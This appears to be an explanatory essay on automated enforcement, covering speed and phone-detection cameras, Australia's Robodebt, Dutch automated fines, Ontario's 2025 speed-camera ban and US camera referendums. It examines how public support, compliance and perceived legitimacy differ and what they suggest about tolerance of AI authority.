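# Public acceptance of automated enforcement as evidence about tolerance of AI authority

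## What automated enforcement is and why it is cited about AI

Automated enforcement means using a machine to detect, decide on or penalise a breach of a rule. The speed camera is the familiar example. Road authorities in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands also use cameras to spot drivers holding a phone, and tax and welfare offices use computers to compare records, pick out people to investigate and send demands for repayment. In some of these schemes an official checks every case before a penalty goes out, while in others an official checks a case only if the person complains.

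In Australia in 2022, cameras accounted for 312,945 fines for using a phone while driving and police officers for 49,397, according to *Camera or cop* (Truelove, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a study of how drivers and police see the two methods. Officers issued all 97,367 phone fines recorded for 2019 in the official series in the National Road Safety Data Hub's *Key insights*. Camera fines first appear in 2020, and by 2022 the yearly total was 3.7 times the 2019 figure, so cameras did more than replace existing patrol work. For speeding, cameras accounted for 2,779,244 fines in 2024 and officers for 544,087. All these counts are somewhat rough because the states define and collect them differently, according to BITRE's *Road safety enforcement data*, the federal dataset behind the 2022 figures.

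### Five steps

Enforcing a rule takes five steps: setting the rule, detecting a breach, deciding the individual case, imposing the penalty and hearing the appeal. Dutch speeding fines are a useful example of how responsibility for these steps can shift, because most of the change came in a single reform, which *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes in detail. Until 1990, a patrol officer who saw a speeding car stopped it, talked to the driver and chose between a warning and a ticket. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor reconsidered the case and could lower the amount or drop the case. If the driver did not pay what the prosecutor offered either, the case could go to a judge. The officer, the prosecutor and the judge could each ask why the driver had been speeding and whether it had put anyone in danger.

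In 1990 the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and set up a central collection agency. From then on, roadside cameras photographed number plates, police clerks entered the data into a network, and the agency's computers generated and sent the fines. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit was the same whatever the circumstances. No official reviewed a case unless the driver appealed to the prosecutor, which few drivers did.

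Other systems automate less of the process. The table compares the Dutch speed camera with the phone-detection cameras of the Australian state of Queensland, the debt notices that Australia's welfare agency sent from 2016 (which the press named Robodebt), and the fraud-risk scores that tax and welfare offices use to choose cases for inspection.

| Step | Speed camera | AI phone camera | Automated debt notice | Fraud-risk score |
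|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | People | People | People | People |
| Detecting a breach | Machine | Machine, then human reviewers | Machine | Machine flags a suspicion; an official investigates |
| Deciding the case | Machine | Official | Machine | Official |
| Imposing the penalty | Machine | Official | Machine | Official |
| Hearing the appeal | People | People | People | People |

The top row is a little too simple. A legislature writes the rule, but designers then have to turn it into software. Bovens and Zouridis point out that these designers must decide what vague legal terms mean and which definitions to use. The designers' choices then apply to every case.

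In Queensland, phone cameras photograph the front seats of every passing vehicle, and software deletes the images in which it finds no likely offence, according to the state government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. Staff at the company that runs the cameras review the remaining images before an authorised officer at the state revenue office makes a decision. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and that 2.7 million of these went to the company's reviewers. About 137,000 cases then got a further human check and about 114,000 ended in a fine, according to the motoring site WhichCar. Human reviewers therefore rejected the great majority of the cases the software had flagged. South Australia also has two rounds of human checking, the second by a trained police officer,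 according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the state's Think! Road Safety.

With the debt notices, by contrast, a later public inquiry found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023). Computers compared the earnings on a person's record at Centrelink, the welfare agency, with what employers had told the tax office. Glenn (2017), who investigated complaints as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, found in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the computers sent a letter about any discrepancy, calculated the debt and in some cases added a ten per cent recovery fee. If the person did not supply earnings for each fortnight, the system used an average instead.

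### Selecting a case and deciding it

A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely a case is to involve error or fraud. An office uses it to choose whom to check, and the check is supposed to establish whether anything is wrong.

Centrelink worked roughly this way before Robodebt. According to Glenn, comparing its records with the tax office's turned up about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. This was far more than staff could look into, so the agency used a risk matrix to pick the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues explain in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that a compliance officer handled each one, asked the person for payslips and, if those did not settle the matter, usually wrote to the employer. Robodebt generated about 20,000 letters a week. The data matching stayed the same, but a mismatch could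 now lead to a debt with no officer involved.

Many agencies use computers both to decide cases and to select the ones an official should decide. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that Dutch tax computers decide about 90 per cent of the 11 million returns people file each year, while fraud-risk rules set the rest aside for an official. In the Dutch child benefit system, the computer decided 77 per cent of applications in 2014. Civil servants handled the rest because the system had flagged them as possible fraud risks, or because they had an international element or lacked data.

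A mistaken selection should lead only to an inspection, while a mistaken decision takes away someone's money or benefit. In practice the difference can be smaller, because officials may treat the selection itself as evidence. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk score helped pick the families whom officials pursued.

### Fixed arithmetic and learned models

Machines also differ in how they get from facts to an output. A rule-based system follows steps that people have written. A speed camera compares a measurement with a limit, and Robodebt divided, subtracted and compared figures. Developers build a learned model by giving it many examples, and a statistical procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. Queensland's phone cameras use such a model, which has to handle glare, odd angles and hands holding things that are not phones. Murray and colleagues add that learned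 models tend to behave less predictably than programmed ones and to pick up biases in their data. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can redo a rule-based system's calculation, but a learned model has no such list of steps to follow.

Official language tends to group automated enforcement with AI. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee uses the term "automated decision-making" for everything from making the final decision to recommending one or gathering facts for it, with or without AI. The committee notes that the practice is older than AI and includes systems that calculate a payment from a formula in a statute.

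Robodebt shows how easily automated enforcement can be mistaken for AI. When the public inquiry reported in July 2023, Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* presented the findings as a warning about government use of "advanced automated and artificial intelligence systems". Anton van den Hengel, who directed an AI research centre in Adelaide, objected in a statement from the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023) that the scheme had used no AI and had only applied human decisions at scale. He was right on the technical point. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI but settled for fixed business rules after Data61, the data-science arm of the national science agency, advised that the data might not be good enough. Whether the distinction mattered to the people who received the scheme's letters is a separate question.

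A system's sophistication is a poor guide to how much of the decision is automated. Queensland's phone-detection cameras use a learned model, but an official makes the decision. Robodebt issued debts automatically using only school-level arithmetic.

### Directives, authority and legitimacy

A machine-issued directive is an order, fine, debt notice or refusal that reaches a person without an official having decided their case. The Dutch speeding fine and the typical Robodebt notice both fit this definition. A Queensland phone fine does not, because an officer looks at the picture and decides. The 312,945 camera fines of 2022 are therefore a measure of automated detection, not a count of machine-issued directives. The driver may not notice the difference, since in either case a letter arrives and no officer has spoken to them.

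The boundary is also less firm than the definition suggests. Bovens and Zouridis report that by the early 1980s, Dutch officials were still formally responsible for every student grant application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. Even a real human check does not always catch a doubtful case. CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* describes a Queensland driver whose notice alleged that he had a phone on his lap, although the two images on the notice show it in a windscreen mount. He could ask the revenue office for a review and, if that failed, go to court.

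AI authority means that people treat an AI system's decisions as binding on them, not just as advice to an official. None of the four systems in the table is a clear case. The speed camera and the debt notice bound people without using AI, while the phone camera uses AI but binds nobody until an officer has decided. A risk score, whether or not it comes from machine learning, gives an official a reason to investigate. These schemes are therefore evidence about AI authority only by analogy.

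Legitimacy has two senses, and arguments about AI in government often switch between them. Perceived legitimacy, which surveys and experiments can measure, is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide and that they ought to obey it. Normative legitimacy is whether the authority is in fact entitled to decide, whatever people believe, and settling that takes legal and moral argument. An authority can have one without the other. For example, the public may trust an agency that is acting outside the law, or despise a camera scheme that a legislature has properly enacted and the courts have upheld.

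### Two opposed inferences

Public reactions matter to researchers partly because of what they may predict. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) suggest that perceptions of fairness could help predict what role algorithms will play in government. They base this on earlier findings that people who see a procedure as fair are more inclined to regard the authority as legitimate and to comply with the law. Automated enforcement has produced public reactions for decades, outside the laboratory and with real money at stake, and people draw two opposite conclusions from that record.

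One argument about AI authority starts with automated traffic enforcement. For decades, drivers have received fines that no officer decided to issue, and most drivers pay them. If people accept a machine's measurement of their speed, the argument goes, they will eventually accept AI systems that decide more important matters.

The other argument is based on welfare. Automated systems pursued benefit recipients in Australia and families claiming childcare support in the Netherlands, and both cases ended in public anger and official inquiries. People who make this argument infer that the public will not tolerate AI in a position of authority either.

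## Support, compliance and legitimacy are different things

Both arguments depend on what it means to accept an automated system. The traffic argument relies on behaviour, since drivers pay their fines, while the welfare argument relies on an attitude, the anger of people who received demands for money. Plenty of people pay a fine while resenting it. A driver who "accepts" speed cameras may approve of them, put up with them, slow down only because of the fine, or believe they ought to obey. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

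### Four kinds of acceptance

Stated support is approval that people express in a poll or a vote. It is the easiest kind of acceptance to measure, but the result depends heavily on the question. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) found that 47 per cent of 2,699 US drivers supported using cameras to ticket people driving more than 10 miles per hour over the limit on residential streets. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 16,000 US drivers for the same research charity, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, found that nearly three in four supported cameras in areas with a high potential for speed-related crashes. The surveys differed in other ways too, so the wording may not explain the whole gap of about 25 points. Still, a question that mentions crashes gives people a reason to support cameras, whereas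 one about tickets on residential streets may make them think of their own driving.

The same person can also hold both views. NPR's *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash* (2026) quotes Carlos Acosta, who worked for the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office for 27 years and got two camera tickets in school zones near his house. He was "all for protecting the kids", but he called the cameras "a money grab". Both tickets came in the middle of the day, when the children were inside. A pollster could have recorded him as a supporter or an opponent, depending on the question.

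Grudging acquiescence means putting up with a scheme without approving of it. Researchers usually have to infer it from what people do not do, such as appeal or protest, but satisfied people do not do these things either. Few Dutch drivers appealed against their computer-generated fines, for example. Some may have thought the fine was fair, others that an appeal was not worth the trouble or had no chance. To separate these groups, researchers have to ask the people who were fined what they thought. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund, did so in an older survey of drivers in 14 big cities. According to its *Most drivers favor red light cameras*, 17 per cent of the drivers who knew about their city's cameras had received a ticket themselves, and only about half of those thought they had deserved it.

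Compliance under threat means obeying to avoid a penalty. One way to measure it is to ask people why they obey. AAA South Jersey's *New Research Finds Most Drivers Think Speeding is Normal* (2026) reports that in the AAA Foundation's 2026 survey, 79 per cent of drivers said they slowed down to avoid a ticket and 72 per cent to avoid a crash. Many drivers must have given both reasons, so the figures do not show how many would slow down for safety alone. A better test is to compare how people behave with and without the threat, but researchers rarely get the chance because governments seldom switch off a whole camera network.

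A felt duty to obey, the core of perceived legitimacy, is the belief that one ought to follow a rule or order whether or not anyone is watching. Surveys usually measure it by asking people whether they should follow an authority's decisions even if they think those decisions are wrong. The answers are hard to interpret because some people who say they "should" obey may only mean that disobeying would have bad consequences for them.

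Among the driver surveys, the closest to this is by Steinbach and colleagues, who used a statistical method to sort drivers into five groups by attitude. One group, 21 per cent of drivers, regarded speed limits as legitimate safety standards and kept to them out of a belief in responsible driving. Another 14 per cent also chose not to speed, but because they thought the risks outweighed the benefits, which is closer to prudence than to duty. Even the first group's view was about speed limits rather than cameras, and a driver can feel bound by the limit while denying that a city has the right to enforce it with a machine.

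Inferring support, compliance or legitimacy from either of the others is risky. Most drivers in the same survey thought posted limits were about right, yet 49 per cent agreed that driving with the flow of traffic was safer than obeying the limit. So people who approve of a rule may still break it. They may also obey a rule they oppose, because a fine deters opponents as well as supporters. Even a sense of duty to obey does not imply support, since someone can campaign to abolish a tax and still believe they should pay it in the meantime.

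### Ontario before and after its ban

Ontario, Canada, provides an unusually good check on these distinctions because pollsters asked about speed cameras before and after the province banned them, and Toronto measured how drivers behaved after the ban.

A 2017 law let Ontario's municipalities run speed cameras in school zones and in "community safety zones", which they designate around places such as playgrounds and hospitals. Premier Doug Ford's Progressive Conservative government brought the law into effect in December 2019. Toronto started with 50 cameras the next month and had 150 by early 2025. Ontario eventually had more than 700, in over 40 municipalities.

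In March 2025 a polling firm surveyed 1,500 Ontario drivers online for CAA South Central Ontario, a motoring club. The club's *CAA study finds more drivers are slowing down for speed cameras* (2025) reports that 73 per cent supported cameras "in target areas such as school zones or near community centres". A local radio station's account of the poll, RED FM's *CAA survey finds 73% of Ontarians support speed cameras* (2025), omits that condition.

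The law already confined cameras to zones of roughly this kind, so the condition matters less than it might seem. The bigger problem is that drivers did not always recognise the zones. Ford complained about a Toronto camera near a motorway exit that was, he said, "not even close to a school". A driver could sincerely support cameras outside schools and be furious about that one. The club recommended careful thought before any expansion into other areas.

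In the same poll, 73 per cent of drivers said they slowed down near a camera, which happens to be the same figure as for support, and 52 per cent said they were unlikely to speed up again afterwards. Forty-six per cent said they avoided roads with cameras. Since this 46 per cent and the 73 per cent who supported cameras add up to 119, at least 19 per cent of drivers must have both supported the cameras and avoided them.

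Meanwhile, people were attacking the cameras. Toronto had counted 325 incidents of vandalism by mid-May 2025 (CP24, *More than 300 Toronto speed cameras have been vandalized this year*, 2025) and more than 800 by mid-September (CP24, *Toronto police investigating three more speed cameras being cut down*, 2025). These counts included damage the city could repair. In one night in September, vandals cut down or damaged 16 cameras. Brad Bradford, a city councillor, called the attacks "coordinated" (CP24, *Nothing but a tax grab*, 2025). One camera, on Parkside Drive, had already come down seven times that year.

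These are counts of incidents, and nobody knows how many people were responsible. A few people with power tools could have caused a large share of them. By comparison, Toronto's cameras generated 94,243 tickets in the first month that all 150 sites were operating, according to the City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement*. The vandalism is good evidence that some people hated the cameras enough to commit a crime, but it is weak evidence of how common that hatred was.

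The same caution applies to larger campaigns elsewhere. During the "yellow vest" protests in France, which began in November 2018, the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that people had put almost 60 per cent of the country's speed cameras out of action. In London in 2023, police recorded hundreds of incidents in which people stole or attacked the cameras that enforce a daily charge on older, more polluting vehicles. In both cases people had a grievance beyond the machines, and the cameras were the part of the policy they could physically attack. The French protests started over fuel taxes, a few months after the government had lowered the speed limit on many rural roads, and many Londoners objected to the charge itself.

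In September 2025 Ford began calling Ontario's speed cameras a "tax grab". He told municipalities to remove them or he would, and on 25 September he announced a ban. He cited poorly signposted cameras and tickets for driving a few kilometres per hour over the limit. When a reporter asked why he had changed his mind about a programme his own government had started, he said it was "out of control" and "things have changed", according to Global News' *Doug Ford plans to ban Ontario speed cameras after ‘tax grab’ gripe* (2025). The associations representing Ontario's police chiefs and its municipalities both defended the cameras.

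The government put the ban in an omnibus bill mostly about permits and red tape (Global News, 2025), and the ban took effect on 14 November. The Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures* argues that a camera does not stop anyone from speeding at the time, because the ticket arrives weeks later, whereas a speed bump works immediately. The province set up a C$210 million fund to help municipalities pay for speed bumps, roundabouts, signs and police enforcement.

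The repeal also shows how far legal authority can differ from public or political approval. Fines for offences before 14 November remained valid, so a driver who received a ticket in October still owed the money, even though the premier had denounced the whole scheme and the legislature was about to abolish it.

Two weeks after the ban, the Angus Reid Institute, a non-profit pollster, asked 853 Ontario adults about it. *Need for speed?* (2025) reports that 49 per cent said it was the wrong move, 38 per cent said it was the right one and the rest were unsure. Among people who had voted for Ford's party that February, 60 per cent backed the ban and 28 per cent opposed it. Among voters for the two main opposition parties, 69 and 67 per cent opposed it. Men over 54 were the only group by age and sex with a majority in favour (54 per cent), while 59 per cent of women the same age thought the ban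 was wrong. In central Toronto, 58 per cent of respondents opposed it.

The two polls' support figures, 73 and 49 per cent, are not directly comparable, so they do not establish that support fell. The motoring club surveyed drivers, while Angus Reid surveyed adults, some of whom do not drive. The club asked about cameras near schools, and Angus Reid asked about a decision the premier had just made. Some people may have answered Angus Reid's question based on their opinion of Ford. Others may have disliked the cameras but thought the province should leave the matter to cities. The safest conclusion is that more people opposed the ban than supported it, and that neither side had a clear majority.

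### What Toronto drivers did without the cameras

The City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) compares speeds from when the cameras were operating with three-day speed studies at the same places after the shutdown. Staff had planned studies at 147 sites and had valid results for 104 by June 2026. Speeds rose at 101 of these, according to CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026).

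The city reports the share of vehicles travelling 1 to 10 kilometres per hour over the limit, 11 to 15 over, and 16 or more over. The table shows the sum of these shares as the number of vehicles over the limit per 1,000.

| Posted limit | Sites | Over the limit with cameras | Over the limit after removal | Increase | Within the limit after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 | 375 | 711 | 336 | 289 |
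| 40 km/h | 53 | 192 | 386 | 194 | 614 |
| 50 km/h or more | 38 | 159 | 415 | 256 | 585 |
| All sites | 104 | 204 | 438 | 234 | 562 |

Out of 1,000 vehicles, roughly 562 kept to the limit without a camera, 234 kept to it only when there was a camera, and 204 exceeded it even with one. While the cameras were on, 796 vehicles in 1,000 complied, but that figure overstates how many drivers accepted the limit, because more than a quarter of those 796 complied only when there was a camera.

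Most of the change was in minor speeding. Of the 234 additional vehicles over the limit, 173 were no more than 10 kilometres per hour over and 61 were more than that. The "nearly 400 per cent" in CP24's headline refers to vehicles at least 16 kilometres per hour over the limit, which rose from about 6 in 1,000 to 29 in 1,000. This is a serious increase on streets near schools, but these drivers were still a small minority.

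The 562 figure is best seen as a ceiling on the number of drivers who kept to the limit out of duty, and the true number could be far lower. Some of the 562 were probably stuck behind a slower car, worried about a crash or just not in a hurry. The province had also told municipalities to put up larger warning signs at former camera sites near schools, which may have slowed some drivers down. Once the cameras had gone, only 289 vehicles in 1,000 kept to the limit on 30 km/h streets, compared with about 600 on faster streets. If a general sense of duty explained most of the compliance, compliance should not vary this much with the speed limit.

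These numbers are uncertain for two reasons. Staff did not compare the 104 sites with similar streets that had never had a camera, so the season or a citywide trend could explain part of the increase. They also checked the short studies against camera data and estimated that the two methods differed by less than one kilometre per hour. That difference is small for an average speed, but it could matter more for the share of vehicles over the limit, because many drivers travel very close to the limit.

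The before and after groups also did not consist of the same drivers. Nearly half of Ontario drivers had told the motoring club that they avoided roads with cameras. If faster drivers were more likely to do this, some of the increase came from their return to these streets rather than from drivers speeding up. The figure of 234 is a net change in traffic and does not show what any particular person did.

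Even so, the cameras probably made some difference, because an earlier evaluation found a similar effect. In that evaluation, researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University concluded that the cameras reduced the proportion of speeding vehicles by 45 per cent. In the 2026 figures, the proportion was 53 per cent lower with cameras than without.

The data do not yet show whether the camera ban has affected deaths. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions in the six months from December 2025, after the ban. In the same months of the previous four years, when cameras were in use, it had 25, 16, 21 and 17. CP24's comparison left out the first of those years, which made the rise look clearer than it was. City staff say they need a longer period to detect a trend.

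### Spread and backlash in the United States

Speed cameras are spreading in the United States but also meeting resistance. According to NPR, more than two dozen states now allow them, recently including Florida, California, Hawaii, Michigan and Minnesota. *Automated Traffic Law Enforcement* (Farmer, 2024) counted 211 American communities with speed cameras and 337 with red-light cameras in 2023. In Florida, a law firm is mapping the school-zone cameras and fighting the tickets in court.

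In July 2026 the Federal Highway Administration removed speed cameras from "Proven Safety Countermeasures", its list of measures recommended to road authorities. The agency cited no new evidence that cameras fail, and told NPR that the change was part of a review to align its safety recommendations with the Trump administration's priorities. An engineer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety pointed to US studies in which cameras cut speeding by 70 per cent or more. The removal therefore shows a loss of political support in Washington, but it is not evidence about whether drivers comply.

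Cameras have usually lost local referendums. TheNewspaper.com, which is hostile to cameras, keeps a *List of Public Votes Against Red Light Cameras and Speed Cameras* that covers 46 votes from 1991 to November 2025. Cameras lost 42 of these. More than 70 per cent of voters opposed cameras in 15 of the defeats, and less than 55 per cent did in nine. The four wins were in East Cleveland (Ohio), Longview (Washington), Pohatcong (New Jersey) and Jersey Village (Texas). Longview's voters had rejected both red light and speed cameras a year before they voted to keep speed cameras.

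In the largest recent vote, on 3 November 2026, 61 per cent of Arizona voters approved Proposition 319, according to ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras* (2026). The measure bars state agencies and local governments from using speed or red-light cameras unless they have a system in place by the end of 2026, according to The State Press' *Proposition 319* (2026). Places that already have cameras must vote in November 2027 on whether to keep them, and again every ten years after that.

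It is unclear what the 61 per cent supported. Wendy Rogers, the state senator who sponsored the measure, asked people to vote yes to "BAN" photo radar. But in *Vote YES on Prop 319 to BAN Photo Radar. It’s a Scam!*, she also told them that a city wanting new cameras would first need its voters' approval, when the measure in fact allows no new systems after 2026. Her party's press release, *Senate Republicans Advance Measure Giving Arizona Voters Final Say on Photo Radar* (Arizona Senate Republicans, 2026), emphasised local control. An opponent writing in the Arizona Public Health Association's *Prop 319 Debate on Arizona PBS KAET Thursday at 5 and 10pm* did not object to periodic local votes but disliked the rest of the measure. A yes vote could therefore have come from someone who wanted every camera gone or someone who only wanted a say. The local votes in 2027 will be a better measure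 of support for the cameras themselves.

Party loyalty explains less in Arizona than it seems to in Ontario. Republicans put Proposition 319 on the ballot, but in the same election Arizonans gave Democrats control of both chambers of the state legislature, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona voters approved most GOP-backed ballot measures* (2026). Some people must have voted for both a Democrat and the restrictions on cameras.

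### A loud minority or inflated polls

There are two common explanations for why cameras do well in polls and are then removed. One is that most people are content with them, but a small group of angry drivers complains loudly enough to frighten politicians. The other is that the polls exaggerate support.

Cameras in the United States have usually not survived public votes, so a loud minority cannot be the whole explanation for the opposition to them. When Cleveland voted in 2014, 77.5 per cent opposed the cameras, and opponents won all 332 of the city's precincts, according to Autoblog's *Public opinion swings hard against traffic cameras* (2014).

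Low turnout among people who weren't angry about the cameras does not seem to explain why cameras lost local referendums, though the dates of the votes allow only a rough test. Nineteen of the 46 votes took place on the day of a national general election, when many people come to vote for other reasons, and voters rejected cameras in 17 of them. They rejected cameras in 25 of the other 27.

The selection of places is a more serious problem. Most communities with cameras have never voted on them, and a referendum is more likely where opponents are already organised or a scheme is unpopular. Forty-two defeats out of 46 is strong evidence about the places that voted, but poor evidence that nine in ten American communities would reject cameras if asked.

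The case that polls overstate support is better, though it needs some qualification. In an IIHS survey of 14 cities, two-thirds of drivers favoured red-light cameras, but the institute acknowledged in the same release that voters in eight cities had rejected them. One of the 14 cities was Houston, where 52.8 per cent of voters opposed the cameras in 2010. Many published figures also come from organisations that favour cameras, and some do not come from a proper sample. According to the City of Brampton, near Toronto, its mayor announced that 86 per cent of participants in a telephone town hall supported the cameras. People who stay on the line for a meeting about community safety are unlikely to be typical.

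But an accurate poll can still fail to predict a vote. Pollsters usually describe an ideal camera, near a school or on a dangerous road. Voters judge the actual scheme, including where the cameras are, how large the fines are and who gets the money. By then they have also heard a campaign, and many have had a ticket. In Ontario, the share of drivers who had received one rose from 17 to 23 per cent in one year. This difference between a general idea and a particular scheme may largely explain the gap between polls and referendums.

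Neither explanation fits Ontario very well. The 38 per cent who welcomed the ban were a minority, but far too many to dismiss as a few vandals and talk-show callers. There was no hidden majority against cameras either, since more people opposed the ban than supported it even after months of the premier's attacks. The supporters' party loyalties mattered more. Ford's own voters favoured the ban by about two to one, most objectors had voted for other parties, and the province never held a referendum.

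## Whether people trust the purpose: safety or revenue

Doug Ford attacked the motive behind Ontario's speed cameras when he called them a "tax grab". Drivers can share that suspicion even if they accept that the camera correctly recorded them speeding.

Trust in purpose is the belief that a scheme serves the aim its operators announce. For speed cameras, it means believing that the authorities installed them to make roads safer and not to collect fines. This differs from believing that the cameras work, since a driver may be sure that the city means well but think cameras only make people brake for a moment. It also differs from agreeing with the rule, since someone may support a 30 km/h limit outside a school and still believe that the city put a camera there for the income.

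People who suspect the purpose of automated enforcement distrust those who run it, such as the council, the police or the contractor, so their suspicion is limited evidence about attitudes to machines in authority. A driver who calls cameras a money grab may not mind a device doing the measuring, and might object just as strongly to a police officer with a ticket quota.

### How common the suspicion is

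Some people support cameras even though they think the main purpose is revenue. In March 2018 the polling firm Ipsos MORI surveyed 2,203 people in Great Britain for the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity. Hill, Chauhan and Cereso (2018) reported in *Automated Enforcement* that 57 per cent thought automated traffic enforcement was mainly there to generate revenue, while 54 per cent supported it in principle and 18 per cent opposed it. At least 11 per cent must therefore have supported it while thinking it was mainly there for revenue. Half thought automated enforcement did not effectively discourage offending, and 83 per cent agreed that drivers only slow down for a speed camera and then speed up again.

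The figure is similar in the United States, where 60 per cent of 1,500 adults surveyed said automated enforcement was "mostly about raising revenue", according to Streetsblog USA's *Four Ways To Build A Better Automated Enforcement Program* (2022). Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, led the study. *The End of Speed Traps and Ticket Quotas* (Ralph, 2022) reports that people with this concern were more opposed to cameras and more distrustful of government. It is not clear which came first. People who already distrust the government may be quicker to suspect its reasons for using cameras, while people who dislike speeding fines may look for a bad motive behind them.

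The suspicion that cameras are meant to raise revenue sometimes has a good basis. In Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases*, Ralph blames the poor start of American camera schemes on "fraud, bribery scandals and kickbacks" in cities such as Anchorage and Chicago. Streetsblog USA reports that more than 80 local governments in the United States get at least half their revenue from traffic fines, although police officers issue most of the tickets that cities use to raise money.

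### Four messages in one survey

Much of the experimental evidence on how to win support for cameras comes from a single American survey. *Seeing Speed Clearly* (Ralph, 2025) explains that participants from Prolific, an online panel firm, each read one of four randomly assigned texts about automated enforcement, then said whether they would vote to approve "traffic safety cameras" in their community. The control text was a plain description, and the other three dealt with revenue, racial justice and the danger of speeding. Ralph and her colleagues published the results in several papers, apparently using the same control group throughout.

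The racial justice text presented cameras as a way to reduce racial bias and limit encounters with the police. Rutgers reports that support was 71 per cent among people who read it and 57 per cent in the control group, with a total sample of 1,468 adults.

*Do perceptions of speeding act as a barrier to automated speed enforcement* (Delbosc, Muir and colleagues, 2025) reports a "large effect size" for the text about danger. It also reports that 65 per cent of respondents thought their community should vote for cameras. If that 65 per cent covers the control group and an equally large group that read about danger, support among those who read about danger must have been about 73 per cent.

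The revenue text made the less obvious argument that cameras stop politicians from using traffic tickets to raise money, because few drivers get a second ticket and the income falls over time. Streetsblog USA reports that people who read it were "two-and-a-half times more likely" to support cameras. This cannot be literally true, because support in the control group was 57 per cent and 2.5 times that is more than 100 per cent. It probably means that the odds of support were 2.5 times as high, which would put support at about 77 per cent.

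| Text | Support for cameras | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 57% | Reported |
| Racial justice | 71% | Reported |
| Danger of speeding | About 73% | Estimated from the 65% average |
| Revenue | About 77% | Estimated from the odds |

The two estimates are rough, but the four figures average just under 70 per cent. That is close to the 71 per cent overall support, among 1,504 people, that *Survey-Based Evaluation of Public Perceptions of Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) gives for the study by Delbosc and colleagues.

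Gains of 14 to 20 points are large for a short text, though with about 377 people in each group, the margin of error on each gain is roughly seven points either way. All three texts were also compared with the same control group. If that group happened to contain unusually many opponents, all three would look more persuasive than they were, so the papers are not independent confirmations of each other. The sample was also better educated and more urban than the US population, with only 4 per cent of participants living in rural areas compared with 22 per cent of Americans.

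Even the control group read a fairly favourable description. According to Streetsblog NYC, it said that cameras would go "at dangerous intersections and along roadways with many crashes". Only 57 per cent supported cameras on those terms. Every group was told this, so the experiment cannot show how much it affected support.

Only one of the three persuasive texts, the one about revenue, directly addressed trust in the purpose of enforcement. The text about danger gave people a reason to agree with the rule. Before reading it, participants had rated the danger of several kinds of driving from 0 to 10. The median score was 10 for drunk driving and 9 for texting, but only 5 for going at least 10 miles per hour over the limit on an arterial (a major through road). Eighty per cent rated speeding on arterials more than a point less dangerous than drunk driving or texting, and 45 per cent rated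 speeding on neighbourhood streets that way.

Ralph found that the text raised support among people who had rated speeding as less dangerous than those offences, but had no significant effect on those who had rated it as equally dangerous. The second result is weak evidence of no effect. Only 9 per cent of participants, or about 34 people per text, rated speeding on arterials as equal to the other offences, so the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. These people were also more likely to support cameras already, which left less room for their support to rise. Delbosc and colleagues add that the text worked best on people whose views about speeding were not extreme.

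The racial justice text offered a different purpose, which could win over people who cared little about speeding but wanted fewer police stops. Rutgers reports no backlash among white people, conservatives or people who approved of racial profiling. The evidence on the last group is limited because only 8 per cent of respondents, at most about 60 people per text, strongly approved of profiling.

The revenue text seems to have worked best, but it overstated its case by claiming that with cameras, "politicians cannot ramp up enforcement to raise revenue". The income from one camera tends to fall. In New York City, only 20 per cent of drivers who got a camera ticket got another, according to Streetsblog USA. But a city can make up for this by adding cameras, extending their hours or fining drivers for smaller offences. A driver who believed the text and then saw the number of cameras triple,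 as it did in Toronto, might trust the city less than before.

### Whether the effect lasts

Participants were asked how they would vote just minutes after reading the text. The question began "Based on the previous description", which invited them to take the description as true. Voters in a referendum get no such instruction, and they have usually heard the opponents' campaign too. Nobody appears to have interviewed the participants again weeks later, or to have tested whether the texts still persuade people who have also heard the other side. Rutgers reports that Ralph expects that "winning public support will be easier than maintaining it".

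Many doubters keep their opinion even after a longer exercise. *Survey-Based Evaluation of Public Perceptions of Automated Speed Enforcement* describes an earlier study of 203 drivers in Minnesota, 103 of whom did not favour speed cameras at the start. Of those 103, 54 had not changed their opinion after working through the survey's material on their objections.

The closest available test of lasting effects involves a hostile message about police officers. The American Automobile Association paid for a billboard that called a rural town with strict speed enforcement a "speed trap". *Caught in Their Own Speed Trap* (Ward, Nobles and colleagues, 2011) compared how often drivers contested their speeding tickets before and after the billboard went up. The rate jumped and did not fall back during the study, even though the billboard made tickets easier to predict and so gave drivers less reason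 to feel ambushed.

This study has the advantage of measuring what drivers did, and over a longer period. The increase was significant only among white drivers, men and drivers from the same state, who could get to court more easily. But drivers may have passed the billboard many times, whereas Ralph's participants read their text once. The billboard also encouraged suspicion, which may be easier to create than to remove. The study suggests that attacking an authority's motives can have lasting effects, but it is not evidence that the effects of a reassuring message would last as long.

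### Visible and hidden cameras

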